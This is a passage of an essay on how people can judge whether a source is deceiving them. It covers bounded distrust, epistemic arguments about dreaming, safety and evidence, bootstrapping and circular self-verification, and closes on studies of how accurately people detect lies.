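Vigilant readers can also learn from sources they distrust. *Bounded Distrust*, an essay by the American blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, argues that biased sources usually follow unwritten rules about which lies they will tell. Readers who know the rules can work out which statements to believe.

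Alexander, a liberal who does not trust FOX News, says he would still believe it if it reported that a gunman had shot twenty people in Yankee Stadium and showed live footage of people fleeing. He would also believe it if it then showed a press conference at which the police said they had arrested a Saudi immigrant, even though this would suit the channel's politics. FOX may slant its coverage, but inventing a massacre or faking a police conference would go far beyond anything it has done before, and could cause a scandal big enough to close it down.

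He contrasts this with a *Washington Post* article whose headline linked Abraham Lincoln to Karl Marx. The article said that Lincoln was almost certainly reading Marx regularly, since he read a newspaper that published Marx. Most of its statements were literally true, but it was paltering, because it was hard to read without concluding that the two men were friends. A reader who knew the rules could believe its plain statements of fact while ignoring what it implied.

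Mowshowitz (2022), in *On Bounded Distrust*, agrees that this is a vital skill and gives six reasons to believe the stadium report. It makes a specific claim about a physical event. If the claim were false, people would soon find out, and being caught would hurt FOX more than the story would help it. The story doesn't suit a channel that opposes gun control. There is live footage, and FOX is not in the habit of telling this kind of lie. If there were no footage and the channel liked to draw attention to mass shootings, Mowshowitz would be only about 95% sure the report was true.

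But Mowshowitz thinks Alexander is too confident about the rules. Alexander says everyone knows where the lines are. Mowshowitz replies that he isn't sure himself, because they seem to have moved within the previous five years, especially during the pandemic. A source may also decide that an occasion is important enough to sacrifice its credibility for a single lie. And readers learn the rules mostly from exposed lies, so if a source has told other kinds of lie without being caught, they will think it more restrained than it is.

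Alexander also describes Soviet citizens who knew that when the government announced a "good" harvest instead of a "glorious" one, there would be famine. To use invented figures, suppose that half of all harvests are good, and that the government says "glorious" in 95% of good years and 5% of bad ones. A citizen who hears "glorious" can then be 95% sure that there will be enough to eat. If the government starts saying it in 80% of bad years, the probability falls to 54%, but the citizen has no way of knowing this until the food runs out. Someone who had stopped believing any announcement might have stored some grain. Alexander admits that reading sources this way is difficult, and that people who can't do it may be safer believing nothing than believing everything.

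### Where vigilance has little to work on

Vigilance should work best when a claim clashes with what the hearer knows and accepting it would leave them worse off. A plausible false claim gives the hearer much less reason for suspicion. Mercier himself once gave twenty euros to a respectable-looking stranger who said he was a hospital doctor, had lost his wallet and needed a taxi. The man's business card was fake, but his story didn't conflict with anything Mercier knew.

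In *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, Mercier says that people judge a broadly plausible claim mainly by its source. If journalists and others who pass on information became unreliable, he says, "then everything stops working". This concedes a great deal to the view that fooled people cannot tell, because that view is about trusted sources that tell plausible lies. Deceivers can also exploit trust that other people have earned. In the experiments in *Misplaced trust* (O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin, 2021), people who trusted science were more likely to believe false claims about an invented virus or genetically modified food if the claims came with scientific references.

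People are also less vigilant about beliefs that don't affect them, as Mercier accepts. This saves effort, but someone who reads a false account of a distant battle may believe it for life, because they never do anything that would show it to be wrong. Having a lot at stake does not always help, since a saver who cares very much whether a pension statement is true may have nothing to compare it with until retirement.

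Both views predict that people will reject most absurd lies from strangers. The views differ on what people do when a trusted source says something plausible and important to them. To test this, researchers could give participants reports containing a few plausible falsehoods, without mentioning lying, and have them use the reports to make decisions about their own money. The researchers would vary how much money was at stake and record how often participants paid for a second opinion. If people are vigilant all the time, they should check more as the stakes rise, even when nothing looks wrong. If belief is the default, higher stakes should make little difference until something arouses suspicion.

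Such an experiment would still not show whether most deception outside the laboratory fails, because researchers would have to know how many deceptions succeed, including those nobody has discovered.

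## The view that those who are not fooled can know it

A saver whose accountant is a skilled fraud may have no way to tell that he is being fooled. Several philosophers think it does not follow that other savers cannot tell that they are not being fooled. Their accountants may be entirely honest, and a person with an honest source may be able to tell things that a deceived person can't.

The dead cannot tell that they are dead, but it doesn't follow that the living cannot tell that they are alive. Soteriou (2017), in *Dreams, agency, and judgement*, attributes this point to the English philosopher Bernard Williams, who made it in a 1978 book on Descartes. Similarly, to be able to tell whether one is drunk, a person must be able to recognise drunkenness when drunk and sobriety when sober, but a person can lack one of these abilities and still have the other. Someone who is very drunk may be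 unable to reach a sensible conclusion about anything, yet a sober person can still know that they are sober.

### Dreamers and people who are awake

Descartes had often dreamt that he was sitting dressed by the fire when he was undressed in bed, and he wondered how he could be sure that he was not dreaming. He later proposed testing whether he could connect his present experience without a break to the rest of his life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015) notes Thomas Hobbes's objection that somebody might merely dream of passing the test. On Williams's view, Hobbes could be right about dreamers without this mattering to people who are awake. Williams thought that dreaming was like being drugged or severely drunk, and that dreamers go wrong because they are in no state to weigh the evidence, not because they weigh it carefully and get the wrong answer.

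Stone (1984), in *Dreaming and Certainty*, calls it a fallacy to infer from dreamers' mistakes that waking people cannot know they are awake. Being wide awake consists of being lucid, alert and clear-headed, and a person needs these same abilities to recognise that they are awake. Someone who lacks them may, for that reason, wrongly believe they have them. Stone calls a state like wakefulness self-recognizing. A person in it can be certain of being in it, as long as nothing suggests otherwise, such as a visit from a man long dead.

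Few states are self-recognizing. Stone points out that beginning philosophy students sometimes make intelligent comments without realising it, because they can't yet tell an intelligent comment from a foolish one. Accurate perception isn't self-recognizing either. Whether an experience is accurate depends on its cause, which lies outside the person's mind, and something else could have caused an experience just like it. So Stone accepts that people can know they are awake and still not know, on that basis, that they aren't hallucinating.

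Having an honest source is much more like accurate perception than like being awake. Faulkner's patient, who believes a charlatan's diagnosis, is as sober and clear-headed as the patient of a real doctor, and the difference lies in the doctor's past. The comparison with drunkenness fits some victims better, such as members of an echo chamber who learned bad standards from the group, but most people who trust a dishonest source have nothing wrong with their judgment. The example of dreaming therefore shows that the inference is invalid as a general rule, but not that people with honest sources can tell that their sources are honest. Showing that requires knowing what they have that the victims lack.

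### The zebra and the painted mule

The American philosopher Ernest Sosa agrees with Williams that people can tell they are not in some conditions which they could not detect if they were. In *Dreams and Skeptics* (2005), Sosa says that people can learn something from a source, such as their own eyesight, an eyewitness or a newspaper, only if the source would not easily have reported it unless it were true. He calls this requirement safety.

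Suppose a visitor to a zoo sees a striped animal and believes it is a zebra. A mule painted with stripes would look the same. If the zoo would never put out a painted mule, her belief is safe, and she can know that the animal is a zebra. If the zoo might easily have done so, she does not know it, even if the animal is a zebra. She may see the same thing and feel equally sure in both cases.

Neither visitor would notice if the animal were a painted mule. Some philosophers have thought this rules out knowledge, because they think a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Sosa gives a counterexample. He drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his block of flats and, on his way down in the lift, knows that it has reached the basement. If it had snagged on the way, which almost never happens, he would still have believed it was there. If Sosa is right, a person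 can know that a source hasn't fooled them even if they wouldn't know if it had.

On this view, it matters a great deal how easily the belief could have been false. Carter and Cowan, in *Safety and Dream Scepticism in Sosa's Epistemology*, explain why dreams are therefore a problem. An evil demon who controls everything one sees is a remote possibility, but people dream every night, and Sosa called the possibility of dreaming "too close for comfort". His solution is that dreamers only imagine forming beliefs, just as they only imagine climbing mountains, so nobody who really believes they are awake is wrong. Soteriou objects that this would reassure only someone who already knew that Sosa's account of dreams was correct. The solution also doesn't help with deception, because the victims of a fraud really do believe what they hear.

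Whether people can know that a source is not deceiving them depends partly on how common deception is around them. Carter and Cowan discuss the well-known example of Barney, who looks at a real barn in a district where most of the apparent barns are only painted fronts. Many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a fake. Sosa, in his later work, disagrees because Barney got the right answer by using good eyesight in suitable conditions. Someone with an honest accountant in a town full of crooked ones is in much the same position as Barney. If knowledge requires safety, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false, then the client does not know that the accountant is honest, and people who are not fooled can know it only where fraud is fairly rare.

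### What the good case adds

Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, says that people who are not fooled have more evidence than people who are. In *Knowledge First* (2014), he compares two cases in which everything appears the same to a woman. In the good case, she has hands and sees them. In the bad case, she is a brain in a vat and only seems to see hands.

A sceptic can argue that the woman has the same evidence in the good case and the bad case, so it would be mere prejudice to think the good case more likely. Since only one of them can be true, neither can then have a probability above 50%. Williamson (2016), in *Knowledge and Belief*, answers that the evidence is not the same. On his view, a person's evidence is what that person knows. In the good case, the woman's evidence includes the fact that she has hands, because she knows it. In the bad case she cannot know this, since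 it is false, and her evidence includes only that she seems to have hands. She therefore cannot rule out the good case when she is in the bad one, but in the good case she can rule out the bad one because she knows that she has hands.

Suppose that one in every 1,000 people with a medical certificate on the wall and a confident manner is a charlatan (an invented figure). The charlatan's patient knows about the certificate and the manner, and given that evidence, the probability that the man is a doctor is 99.9%. The real doctor's patient may know that he *is* a doctor. If so, that fact is part of the patient's evidence, and the probability given that evidence is 100%. The charlatan's patient has less evidence but cannot tell that any is missing.

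Williamson considers an objection to his own view, that evidence seems useless if people can't tell whether they have it. He replies that people can't always tell whether they have evidence, whatever kind of evidence it is. When you watch a room slowly grow dark, what you can see changes so little from one moment to the next that you can't tell it has changed. If evidence that seemed the same always were the same, your evidence would never change from one moment to the next, so you would have the same evidence in the dark room as in the light one, which is absurd. Your evidence must therefore change at some moments without your being able to know it.

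This is a good argument against the idea that people always know what their evidence is. It less clearly justifies so large a gap between the two patients, since the changes in the darkening room are tiny. An opponent can adopt a weaker principle, that people have equally good grounds when things appear *exactly* the same to them. Williamson replies by asking why exact sameness of appearance should matter so much, if not because people can't tell the cases apart, and he thinks he has already refuted that reason.

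He also answers people who distrust their own judgment because it has failed before. Philosophers and scientists were once certain they knew that space is Euclidean, but it is not. According to Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, this shows that humans can be wrong about what they know, not that they know nothing of the kind. Likewise, a man whose first accountant robbed him has learned that he can misjudge who is honest. He may still know that his second accountant is honest, though someone who has been wrong five times out of six should be more hesitant to claim this.

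### Are the victims unreasonable?

Many philosophers think Williamson's view is unfair to the victims. They are internalists about justification, which means they think two people whose minds are alike on the inside are equally justified in their beliefs, even if one is the victim of a perfect deception. Turri collects statements of this view in *The Radicalism of Truth-insensitive Epistemology*. Richard Feldman says that someone whose evidence happens to mislead has exactly the same reasons as someone whose evidence does not. Laurence BonJour says that brains in vats have good reasons for their beliefs, "precisely the same reasons that we ourselves possess", and that this is beyond question at an intuitive level. It seems harsh to call the charlatan's patient irrational when he did everything the other patient did.

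Williamson agrees that the victims are not to blame, but he distinguishes an excuse from a justification. He thinks only knowledge is fully justified. The brain in the vat has an excellent excuse for believing that it has hands, since for all it knows, it does know this. Heil explains in *Finding Excuses for J=K* that defenders of this view accuse their opponents of confusing excuses with justifications, and that Jessica Brown has challenged the account of excuses that Williamson uses to support the accusation.

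Turri tested whether other people share the internalists' intuition. In one experiment, 961 Americans read one of two stories. In one, Maria, a watch collector, consults an extremely accurate inventory, which lists a particular Rolex. Some participants read that she owned the watch and others that she didn't. Turri asked what she should believe, or what her evidence justified her in believing, among other wordings. Across both stories, 72% recommended outright belief when the belief was true, but only 28% when it was false. In another experiment, 91 people compared a man who was looking at a fox and a brain in a vat that seemed to see one. Of these, 72 thought the man had better evidence, 18 thought the evidence was equally good, and one thought the brain's was better. When Turri asked other participants about blame, it made no difference whether the belief was true, since about a fifth thought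 the man could be blamed and about a fifth thought the brain could.

So the internalist intuition is far from universal, and many people seem to distinguish having good evidence from being blameless, as Williamson does. But Turri had told the participants whether each belief was true, which is hard to set aside when judging what somebody ought to believe. Even when Maria's belief was false, the most common answer was that she should think she *probably* owned the watch, which is a reasonable response to an accurate but imperfect list.

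Internalists can also accept much of the case against the original inference. They agree that a false belief is not knowledge, so they can say that the real doctor's patient knows something the charlatan's patient does not, although the two are equally reasonable. The two sides disagree about how to judge the victim. Neither view gives the patients a way to tell which of them is the victim.

### Rule M

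Someone who claims not to have been fooled can be asked, "But wouldn't a victim say the same?" Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality, thinks this question underlies a mistaken kind of modesty, which he formulates as a principle called Rule M.

The description "I have a better than average way of finding the truth" is general enough to fit people who rely on the Bible, on the words of Muhammad or on Bayes' theorem. As a group they are wrong at some average rate, and most of them believe that they are exceptions. Under Rule M, each of them must assume that they are wrong as often as the group is on average, and ignore whatever is particular to their own method. If the rule were applied to sources, everyone who has "an adviser I have good reason to trust" would have to use the average rate of fraud among such advisers, whatever else they know about their own.

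Yudkowsky argues that this leads to absurd results. People who are dreaming usually believe they are awake. If a third of the moments when people believe this occur in dreams, then under Rule M you should think there is a 33% chance that you are asleep now. You could not reply that your present experience is much more detailed and orderly than a dream, because that would be treating yourself as an exception. (A third is too high, since people do not dream all night, but even 5% would be a strange estimate for someone who is plainly awake.) Yudkowsky thinks Rule M goes wrong because it discards evidence, whereas probability theory requires people to use all of it.

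Whether waking experience is really so distinctive is an empirical question. The philosopher J. L. Austin thought it obvious that dreaming of being presented to the Pope is not just like being presented to the Pope, and Leite defends Austin's use of such ordinary knowledge about dreams against the sceptic. But one reader of Yudkowsky's argument replied that some dreams are vivid, and remembered taking that vividness, while dreaming, as evidence of being awake. This weakens the evidence without eliminating it. If a kind of experience is a hundred times as common in waking life as in dreams, having it is strong evidence that one is awake, even if no dreamer ever notices its absence.

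Another reader objected that hardly anyone believes Rule M. Sensible people are modest about particular subjects, for instance when they disagree with experts about medicine, and can have good reasons for modesty there without adopting it everywhere. This seems right, and it limits what Yudkowsky's argument against the rule achieves. The group's average is a sensible first estimate, and someone who knows nothing that distinguishes their own case from the others is right to keep it.

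### Stripes in the rain

Suppose 1,000 zoos each appear to have a zebra, but 50 of these animals are painted mules. (All the numbers here are invented.) One visitor stands in front of each animal. A visitor who knows only this should think there is a 5% chance that hers is a mule.

Suppose every visitor has read Williams and Williamson and says, "A person looking at a mule couldn't tell, but I am looking at a zebra, so I can know that I am." Of the 1,000 visitors, 950 are still right and 50 are still wrong. The argument may correctly describe what the 950 know, but it doesn't help a visitor who wonders whether she is one of the 50.

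A detail of her own situation might justify a lower estimate. Suppose it rains hard on all the zoos. The 950 zebras keep their stripes. Of the 50 mules, 40 have cheap paint, which runs on 36 of them, and 10 have waterproof paint, so 14 mules keep their stripes too. If she has watched her animal through the storm and seen no change, she can lower her estimate of the chance that it is a mule from 5% to about 1.5%. Under Rule M she would stay at 5%, which would be a mistake, because she has seen something that most visitors to the dishonest zoos did not see.

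If all 50 dishonest zoos had used waterproof paint, she would have learned nothing from the storm. The stripes would have survived the rain whether or not they were painted, and the chance would still be 5%.

Some details reassure people when they should make them more suspicious. Suppose 190 of the 950 zebras, or 20%, have a striped foal beside them. Because visitors find a foal very convincing, 30 of the 50 dishonest zoos paint a young donkey as well. Then 220 visitors see a foal, and 30 of them are looking at a mule. A foal should raise a visitor's estimate that she is looking at a mule from 5% to nearly 14%, though it will probably make her feel safer. Already knowing Madoff probably reassured his investors in the same way.

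To use a detail such as the foal correctly, the visitor needs its likelihood ratio, which depends on how often dishonest zoos arrange one. She can't learn that by looking harder at the foal. If only one dishonest zoo in twenty arranges a foal, the chance of a mule falls to 1.3%, so the same sight could mean a chance anywhere from 1.3% to 14%, depending on how common the practice is among dishonest zoos. Asking the keeper won't help, because the keepers at all 1,000 zoos will tell her that the animal is a zebra.

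## The view that no source can vouch for itself

Thomas Reid thought it would be ridiculous to settle doubts about a man's honesty by asking him whether he is honest. An honest man and a competent liar would both say yes, so the answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is no evidence either way.

Reid was concerned less with liars than with human reason. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, quotes the remark as part of Reid's objection to philosophers such as Descartes, who had tried to prove by reasoning that reason is trustworthy. Reid thought any such proof amounts to taking our faculties' "own testimony for their veracity". Almost everybody agrees with him about the liar, but it is harder to know what to conclude about reason, eyesight and memory, because people need them to check anything at all.

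### Looking to see whether eyesight works

The American philosopher William Alston gave the problem its modern name in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). An argument is epistemically circular if it defends a source's reliability with premises that depend on that same source.

Suppose someone looks out of the kitchen window and believes there is a goldfinch outside. A friend can go and check, but the friend relies on eyesight too. A camera could record the scene, but somebody has to look at the photograph, and if another instrument analyses the photograph, somebody has to read its output. Alston imagines a science of ecology so exact that it could predict a goldfinch at that spot, much as astronomers worked out where Neptune was before anyone had seen it. But scientists would need observations to build such a science, and more observations to make the prediction.

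Defending the senses by their results also requires using them. People point out that relying on the senses lets us predict and control what happens, and that different observers usually agree. But we learn whether a prediction came true by looking, and what other observers think by listening to them.

Alston calls a source *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from that source. He thinks perception, memory, reasoning and awareness of one's own mind are probably all basic. Someone who checks a memory against a diary still has to remember writing the diary, and nobody can argue that reasoning is reliable without reasoning. Alston does not claim to have proved that these sources are basic, and allows that some argument he has not considered might support a source's reliability without relying on that source.

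This kind of circularity is easy to miss because the conclusion is not one of the premises. The premises are only that on a certain day someone believed there was a goldfinch, and that there was one. The argument is circular because of how people know those premises, so it can look exactly like a good argument when written down.

### A hundred correct reports

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver called Roxanne, who has never checked whether her petrol gauge is accurate. Every day she reads the gauge, believes what it shows, and notes that the gauge and the tank agree. After many days of this she concludes that the gauge is reliable. This is called bootstrapping, which means building a track record for a source by counting its reports as correct because the source made them.

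A newspaper reader can do the same. Suppose a woman moves to a town with one newspaper and knows nothing about how accurate it is. Each day for 100 days she picks a local story and reasons as follows.

1. The newspaper reports that the council has raised the parking charge.
2. So the council has raised the parking charge.
3. So the newspaper was right about the parking charge.

At the end she has 100 reports in her notebook, all marked correct. She infers that the newspaper has a perfect record and must be very reliable.

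The reasoning goes wrong somewhere, and philosophers have objected to almost every step. The final inference would be a good one if the record were real, because a newspaper that gets only 70% of its stories right has less than one chance in a million billion of getting 100 in a row right. Step 3 is also hard to reject. If she believes that the charge has gone up, and can see that the newspaper reported it, she can hardly remain undecided about whether the newspaper was right.

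A more promising objection is that small risks add up. Someone who is 99% sure of each of 100 reports should expect about one mistake, and so should not believe that the record is perfect. But Barnett points out that the same problem arises with a much shorter record. A gauge that showed one of five possible readings at random would be right ten times in a row only about once in ten million tries, while one that is right 99.9% of the time would do so in 99% of tries. Ten days of bootstrapping would therefore make Roxanne confident before the small risks had added up to much.

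That leaves step 2. The reader's only reason to believe that the council had raised the charge was that the newspaper said so, and she had no reason yet to think the newspaper was reliable.

Her notebook would have looked the same if the newspaper had been worse. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that the newspaper is careful, with 98% of its reports true, or careless, with only 70% true. (These figures are invented.) If she had attended the council meetings and compared what she heard with what she read, she would have found about 2 errors in 100 reports from a careful newspaper and about 30 from a careless one. But because she marked each report correct on the newspaper's word, her notebook would show 100 out of 100 in either case, which is just the number of reports she read. That result is equally likely with either newspaper, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance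 that the newspaper is careful is still 50%.

Under Barnett's rule, if she has no other reason to think a report true or false, her confidence in it should equal the average of the newspaper's possible reliabilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Here that is half of 98% plus half of 70%, or 84%, so she should expect about 84 of the 100 reports to be true. This is exactly halfway between the 98 she would expect from a careful newspaper and the 70 she would expect from a careless one, so it favours neither. By treating every report as certain, she raised the expected number to 100, which fits a careful newspaper far better, and all the confidence she gained in the newspaper came from that mistake.

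### Investigations that cannot go wrong

In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum describes the fault more generally. He calls an investigation "no-lose" if the investigator starts without justification for believing some claim, knows that the investigation will not justify rejecting it, and knows that if the claim is true, the investigation will justify believing it. He argues that no correct theory of justification would allow such an investigation, apart from a few special cases such as memory loss.

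In his example, a king has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a great seducer. On pain of death, he orders the jester to tell the court about his conquests, with true stories if the rumour is true and convincing made-up ones if it is false. The jester obeys, and his stories happen to be true. But the king has learned nothing about the rumour, since he had arranged to hear convincing stories either way.

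Vogel had already raised a difficulty for this diagnosis. The process by which people come to believe that they are conscious can never lead them to any other conclusion, but it is surely reliable. Titelbaum replies that conscious people never lack justification for believing that they are conscious, so they never gain it by investigating. The newspaper reader, by contrast, began with no reason to think her newspaper reliable.

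A reader who wants to learn something from the newspaper alone therefore has to look for a result that could count against it, such as a contradiction between what it said in March and what it said in June. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* defends this approach, arguing that a critical listener can judge how reliable a witness is from the witness's own statements, if there are enough of them. Suppose the reader thinks her newspaper is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that 80% of careless newspapers contradict themselves at some point during the 100 days, but only 20% of careful ones do. If she finds no contradiction, the chance that hers is careful rises from 50% to 80%, although she has consulted nothing else. But this works only because careless newspapers tend to contradict themselves, and an editor who invented the stories and kept them consistent would pass the test as easily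 as an honest one.

### Knowledge that comes too easily

Stewart Cohen, another American philosopher, showed in 2002 that the same trouble can arise without a track record. He imagines buying a red table for his son, who worries that it might be white with red lights shining on it. Cohen could reply that the table looks red, so it is red, so it is not a white table under red lights. The logic is correct, but the boy would be right not to feel reassured. According to *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, Cohen finds it very implausible that anyone could rule out the lights this way. He also suspects that people who think they can were wrong to think they knew the table's colour.

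This is a problem for philosophers who hold that people who are not fooled can know that they are not. If a visitor to an honest zoo knows that she is looking at a zebra, it seems that she can infer that it is not a painted mule. If a patient knows that his doctor is a real one because the doctor said so, he can infer that the doctor is not a charlatan. Both conclusions are true, but neither person has done anything to check them.

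Cohen blames any theory on which people can gain knowledge from a source before they know that it is reliable. The obvious remedy is to require them to establish its reliability first, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, this revives an ancient Greek puzzle called the problem of the criterion. To establish that a source is reliable, people must already know that some of its reports are true. They can learn that from a second source, but only after using a third to establish that the second is reliable. Nobody has an endless supply of sources, so people eventually have to go back to one they have already used.

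The philosopher James Van Cleve concluded that we must either accept some easy knowledge or have no knowledge at all. The dispute continues, and *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) asks why people shouldn't be able to use a legitimate way of forming beliefs to certify itself.

### Accepting some circles

Reliabilists, who hold roughly that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, can answer that sometimes they should. If people's eyes are reliable, they are justified in believing that there is a goldfinch outside, even if they have never thought about whether their eyes are reliable. They can then collect many such beliefs and infer that their eyesight is reliable. Alston defends this reasoning by distinguishing *being justified* in a belief from *justifying* it with an argument, which people often confuse. The premises about goldfinches have to be justified, but nobody needs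 to have argued for them.

Alston admits that the argument cannot persuade someone who really doubts the senses, because that person will doubt the premises too. He also thinks that no one, whatever the belief, can justify it, then justify everything used to justify it, and so on until nothing is left to question. But he thinks people can have plenty of justified beliefs without doing this.

Vogel objects that reliabilism also seems to approve of Roxanne, whose gauge happens to be accurate. Richard Fumerton, another critic, calls the use of perception to justify perception "blatant, indeed pathetic, circularity", and takes it as a reason to reject reliabilism and similar theories. One reply is that such arguments fail only when somebody doubts the source, because they cannot remove the doubt. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, nobody in the story doubts Roxanne's gauge.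 She doesn't know whether it is accurate, and reading it repeatedly still seems the wrong way to find out.

Alston himself later conceded, in a 1993 book, that merely showing that a source can support itself *if it is reliable* is "to offer a stone instead of bread". The same can be shown of a crystal ball, because if gazing into it were a reliable way to learn things, a gazer could use it to compile an excellent record for it. People ask whether a source is reliable because they want to separate good sources from bad ones, and this kind of support does not help them do that. Readers of an honest newspaper and readers of a dishonest one have the same notebook, and neither group can tell from it which newspaper they have. This is so even if, as a reliabilist can say, bootstrapping gives the first group something it does not give the second.

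Defenders of circular support also argue that banning it altogether would leave a reflective person with no justified beliefs. Suppose nobody could be justified in believing that a source is reliable by trusting that same source. People might be able to support memory with eyesight, and eyesight with something else, but they have only a few kinds of source and could not return to one they had already used. The chain would therefore end in sources that nothing supports. A reflective person who followed it to the end would see that all their beliefs depended on sources they had no right to consider reliable. These defenders conclude that such a person should not trust any source.

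The British philosopher Crispin Wright does not accept the last step. He thinks people are entitled to rely on perception without any evidence for it, because nobody can investigate anything without taking something for granted. His critics say this shows only that trusting the senses is practical, which a sceptic could accept. I still think the argument against a complete ban is fairly strong, but it applies only to sources that people cannot do without. The local newspaper is not one of these, because someone who stops believing it can still rely on their eyes, memory and neighbours.

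### Asking a knave whether he is a knight

Barnett distinguishes bootstrapping from what he calls self-verification, a more direct procedure in which the source itself states that it is reliable. He imagines an island of knights, who answer every yes-or-no question correctly; knaves, who answer every one incorrectly; and fools, who answer at random. A visitor, Raymond, asks an islander "Are you a knight?", hears "yes", and believes it.

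Raymond has made a mistake, but his question can at least get an unwelcome answer, which Roxanne's procedure cannot. How much he learns from a "yes" depends on who lives on the island.

| Islanders | Who says "yes" | Chance that someone who says "yes" is a knight |
|---|---|---|
| 50 knights, 50 fools | 50 knights, 25 fools | 67%, up from 50% |
| 50 knights, 50 knaves | 50 knights, 50 knaves | 50%, as before |
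| 100 knights, 100 fools, 100 knaves | 100 knights, 50 fools, 100 knaves | 40%, up from 33% |

If the only bad sources are fools, it is useful to ask an islander whether he is a knight. A "no" shows that he isn't, since no knight would say it, and a "yes" is some evidence that he is. But a "yes" is weaker evidence than his word that another islander is a knight, which would have a 75% chance of being true. A fool who is wrong about himself always claims to be a knight, while a fool who is wrong about someone else sometimes calls a knight a fool, so false claims to be a knight are more common than false claims that someone else is one.

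The question is useless on an island of knights and knaves. On the island with all three, a "yes" raises the chance that the speaker is a knight and the chance that he is a knave to 40% each. On average, his answers to other questions are right half the time, just as they were before Raymond asked.

Real deceivers tell the truth about most things and lie when it benefits them, because someone who lied about everything, like the knave in logic puzzles, would soon be caught. But when asked whether they are honest, they say yes, as a knave would. Asking a source about itself can therefore expose carelessness or confusion, but it reveals almost nothing about whether the source is dishonest.

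Barnett concludes that, with some qualifications, using a doubtful source to judge its own reliability is not *especially* wrong. But he thinks people should not believe such a source about anything, whether its own honesty or the weather, until they have some reason to think it reliable. On his view, Roxanne went wrong on the first day, when she believed that the tank was full.

Barnett suggests that our own faculties may differ from outside sources such as gauges and other people. We may be justified in trusting our eyes and memory without first having reason to think they are reliable. If so, there is nothing wrong with using them to check themselves, but the reader with the notebook is still wrong to trust the newspaper. Barnett only sketches this idea, and Reid would have rejected it, because he counted other people's word, along with perception and memory, among the sources we naturally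 trust.

### Whose experience of witnesses?

Attempts to justify trust in testimony in general can also be circular. Hume, like later reductionists, based trust in witnesses on experience. C. A. J. Coady asked whose experience he meant. If Hume meant the experience of humankind, each of us knows about nearly all of it from what others have said or written, so we would be using testimony to show that testimony is reliable. If he meant each person's own observations, nobody has observed nearly enough to justify that trust.

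A reductionist can reply that ordinary life provides more checks than Coady allows. A neighbour says the shop is open, and it is. A timetable lists a train at 9.15, and one comes. Anyone who lives among other people has confirmed thousands of such reports with their own eyes, and any of them could have been false. This seems right, and such checks are good evidence about the kinds of report people have checked. But they are poor evidence about distant wars or an investment fund's accounts, where lies are harder to discover and may be much more profitable.

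Coady also argued that testimony could not be wholly unreliable, because if people's reports had no connection with the facts, nobody could learn what their words meant or even recognise them as reports. Alston discusses a similar argument about perception, that we could not share a language without reliable senses. He answers that we know how people acquire languages only by observing them, so the argument itself relies on perception. Even if Coady is right, people can share a language even if many of them lie, so a saver cannot use his argument to tell whether a particular accountant is lying.

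Non-reductionists avoid Coady's charge because they do not require evidence that testimony is reliable before someone may believe it. But they have more trouble with the notebook. If the newcomer may believe each report in the local newspaper simply because she has no reason to doubt it, they have to explain why she may not add up 100 of these beliefs and conclude that the newspaper is excellent. They could answer, as Barnett does, that she needs to be justified in trusting the newspaper before she can use its reports this way, but this gives up much of what they wanted to defend.

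### One source or all of them

Circularity can be global, concerning all of a person's faculties together, or local, concerning one particular source. Global circularity is unavoidable if Alston is right, since a person who tried to check all their faculties at once would have nothing left to check them with. But he also thinks that people may be able to set aside any *single* assumption and support it with others. He compares this to tying something down with a rope. We can tie down any one belief as securely as we like, but we cannot also tie down the rope, the rope that holds that one, and so on.

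Roxanne can check the gauge without relying on it by putting a dipstick in the tank. She has to trust her eyes to read the dipstick, and she cannot prove that they are reliable without using them. But she was already trusting them to read the gauge, and she can see that the dipstick is dry even if the gauge reads "full". The newspaper reader can likewise go to a council meeting. What she hears there does not depend on what the newspaper prints, so she may find that the newspaper was wrong.

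The global problem is not evidence against any particular source, though people sometimes treat it as if it were. A saver might argue that he has no reason to trust his accountant because nobody can ultimately prove anything. But the clients of honest accountants and the clients of crooks are equally unable to prove that their eyes and memories are reliable. The global problem therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and should not make the saver any more suspicious of his accountant than he was before.

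People cannot avoid relying on their senses, but they can avoid relying on a guru's word about himself. A guru's follower might still use this view to defend his trust, arguing that everybody's trust is circular in the end, since other people trust their eyes because of what they see and he trusts the guru because of what the guru says. But he needs eyes and ears even to learn what the guru teaches. He can also use them to check whether the guru's predictions come true, and he would still have them if he stopped believing the guru.

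Local circles are harder to notice when they pass through several people. Suppose a saver checks a fund's annual statement by calling the auditor at the number printed on it, and the person who answers confirms every figure. The saver seems to have consulted a second source, but she has only the fund's word that the number belongs to an auditor. If the fund is a fraud, the person who answered may work for it. The saver can break this circle by getting the auditor's number from a source other than the fund.

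Sometimes we cannot independently check even a single source on the point that matters. If only one sailor survives a shipwreck, nobody else can say what happened on board. Investigators can compare his account of the storm with weather records kept on shore. If the two match, that is good evidence that he tells the truth about storms. It is much weaker evidence about whether he left the others to drown, because a man who had done so would have every reason to describe the storm correctly.

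## How often lies are noticed, and by what means

When only one person can say what happened, people often judge whether that person looks and sounds honest. American courts instruct jurors to consider a witness's demeanour and manner of testifying. Psychologists have tested such judgments in many experiments. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 reports, in which 24,483 people judged statements by 4,435 speakers.

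### Judging by words and manner

In a typical experiment, about 40 judges each assessed 16 strangers, who each spoke for a little under a minute. Usually half of the statements were lies. The judges had to decide who was lying without training, a lie detector or any way to check the facts.

The judges scored 54% on average, as mentioned earlier, which is a little better than guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Results varied fairly little between experiments. Of 292 groups of judges, the best averaged 73% and the worst 31%, but fewer than one in seven scored above 60%. Groups that caught more lies also tended to reject more truths, so they were probably more suspicious rather than more perceptive.

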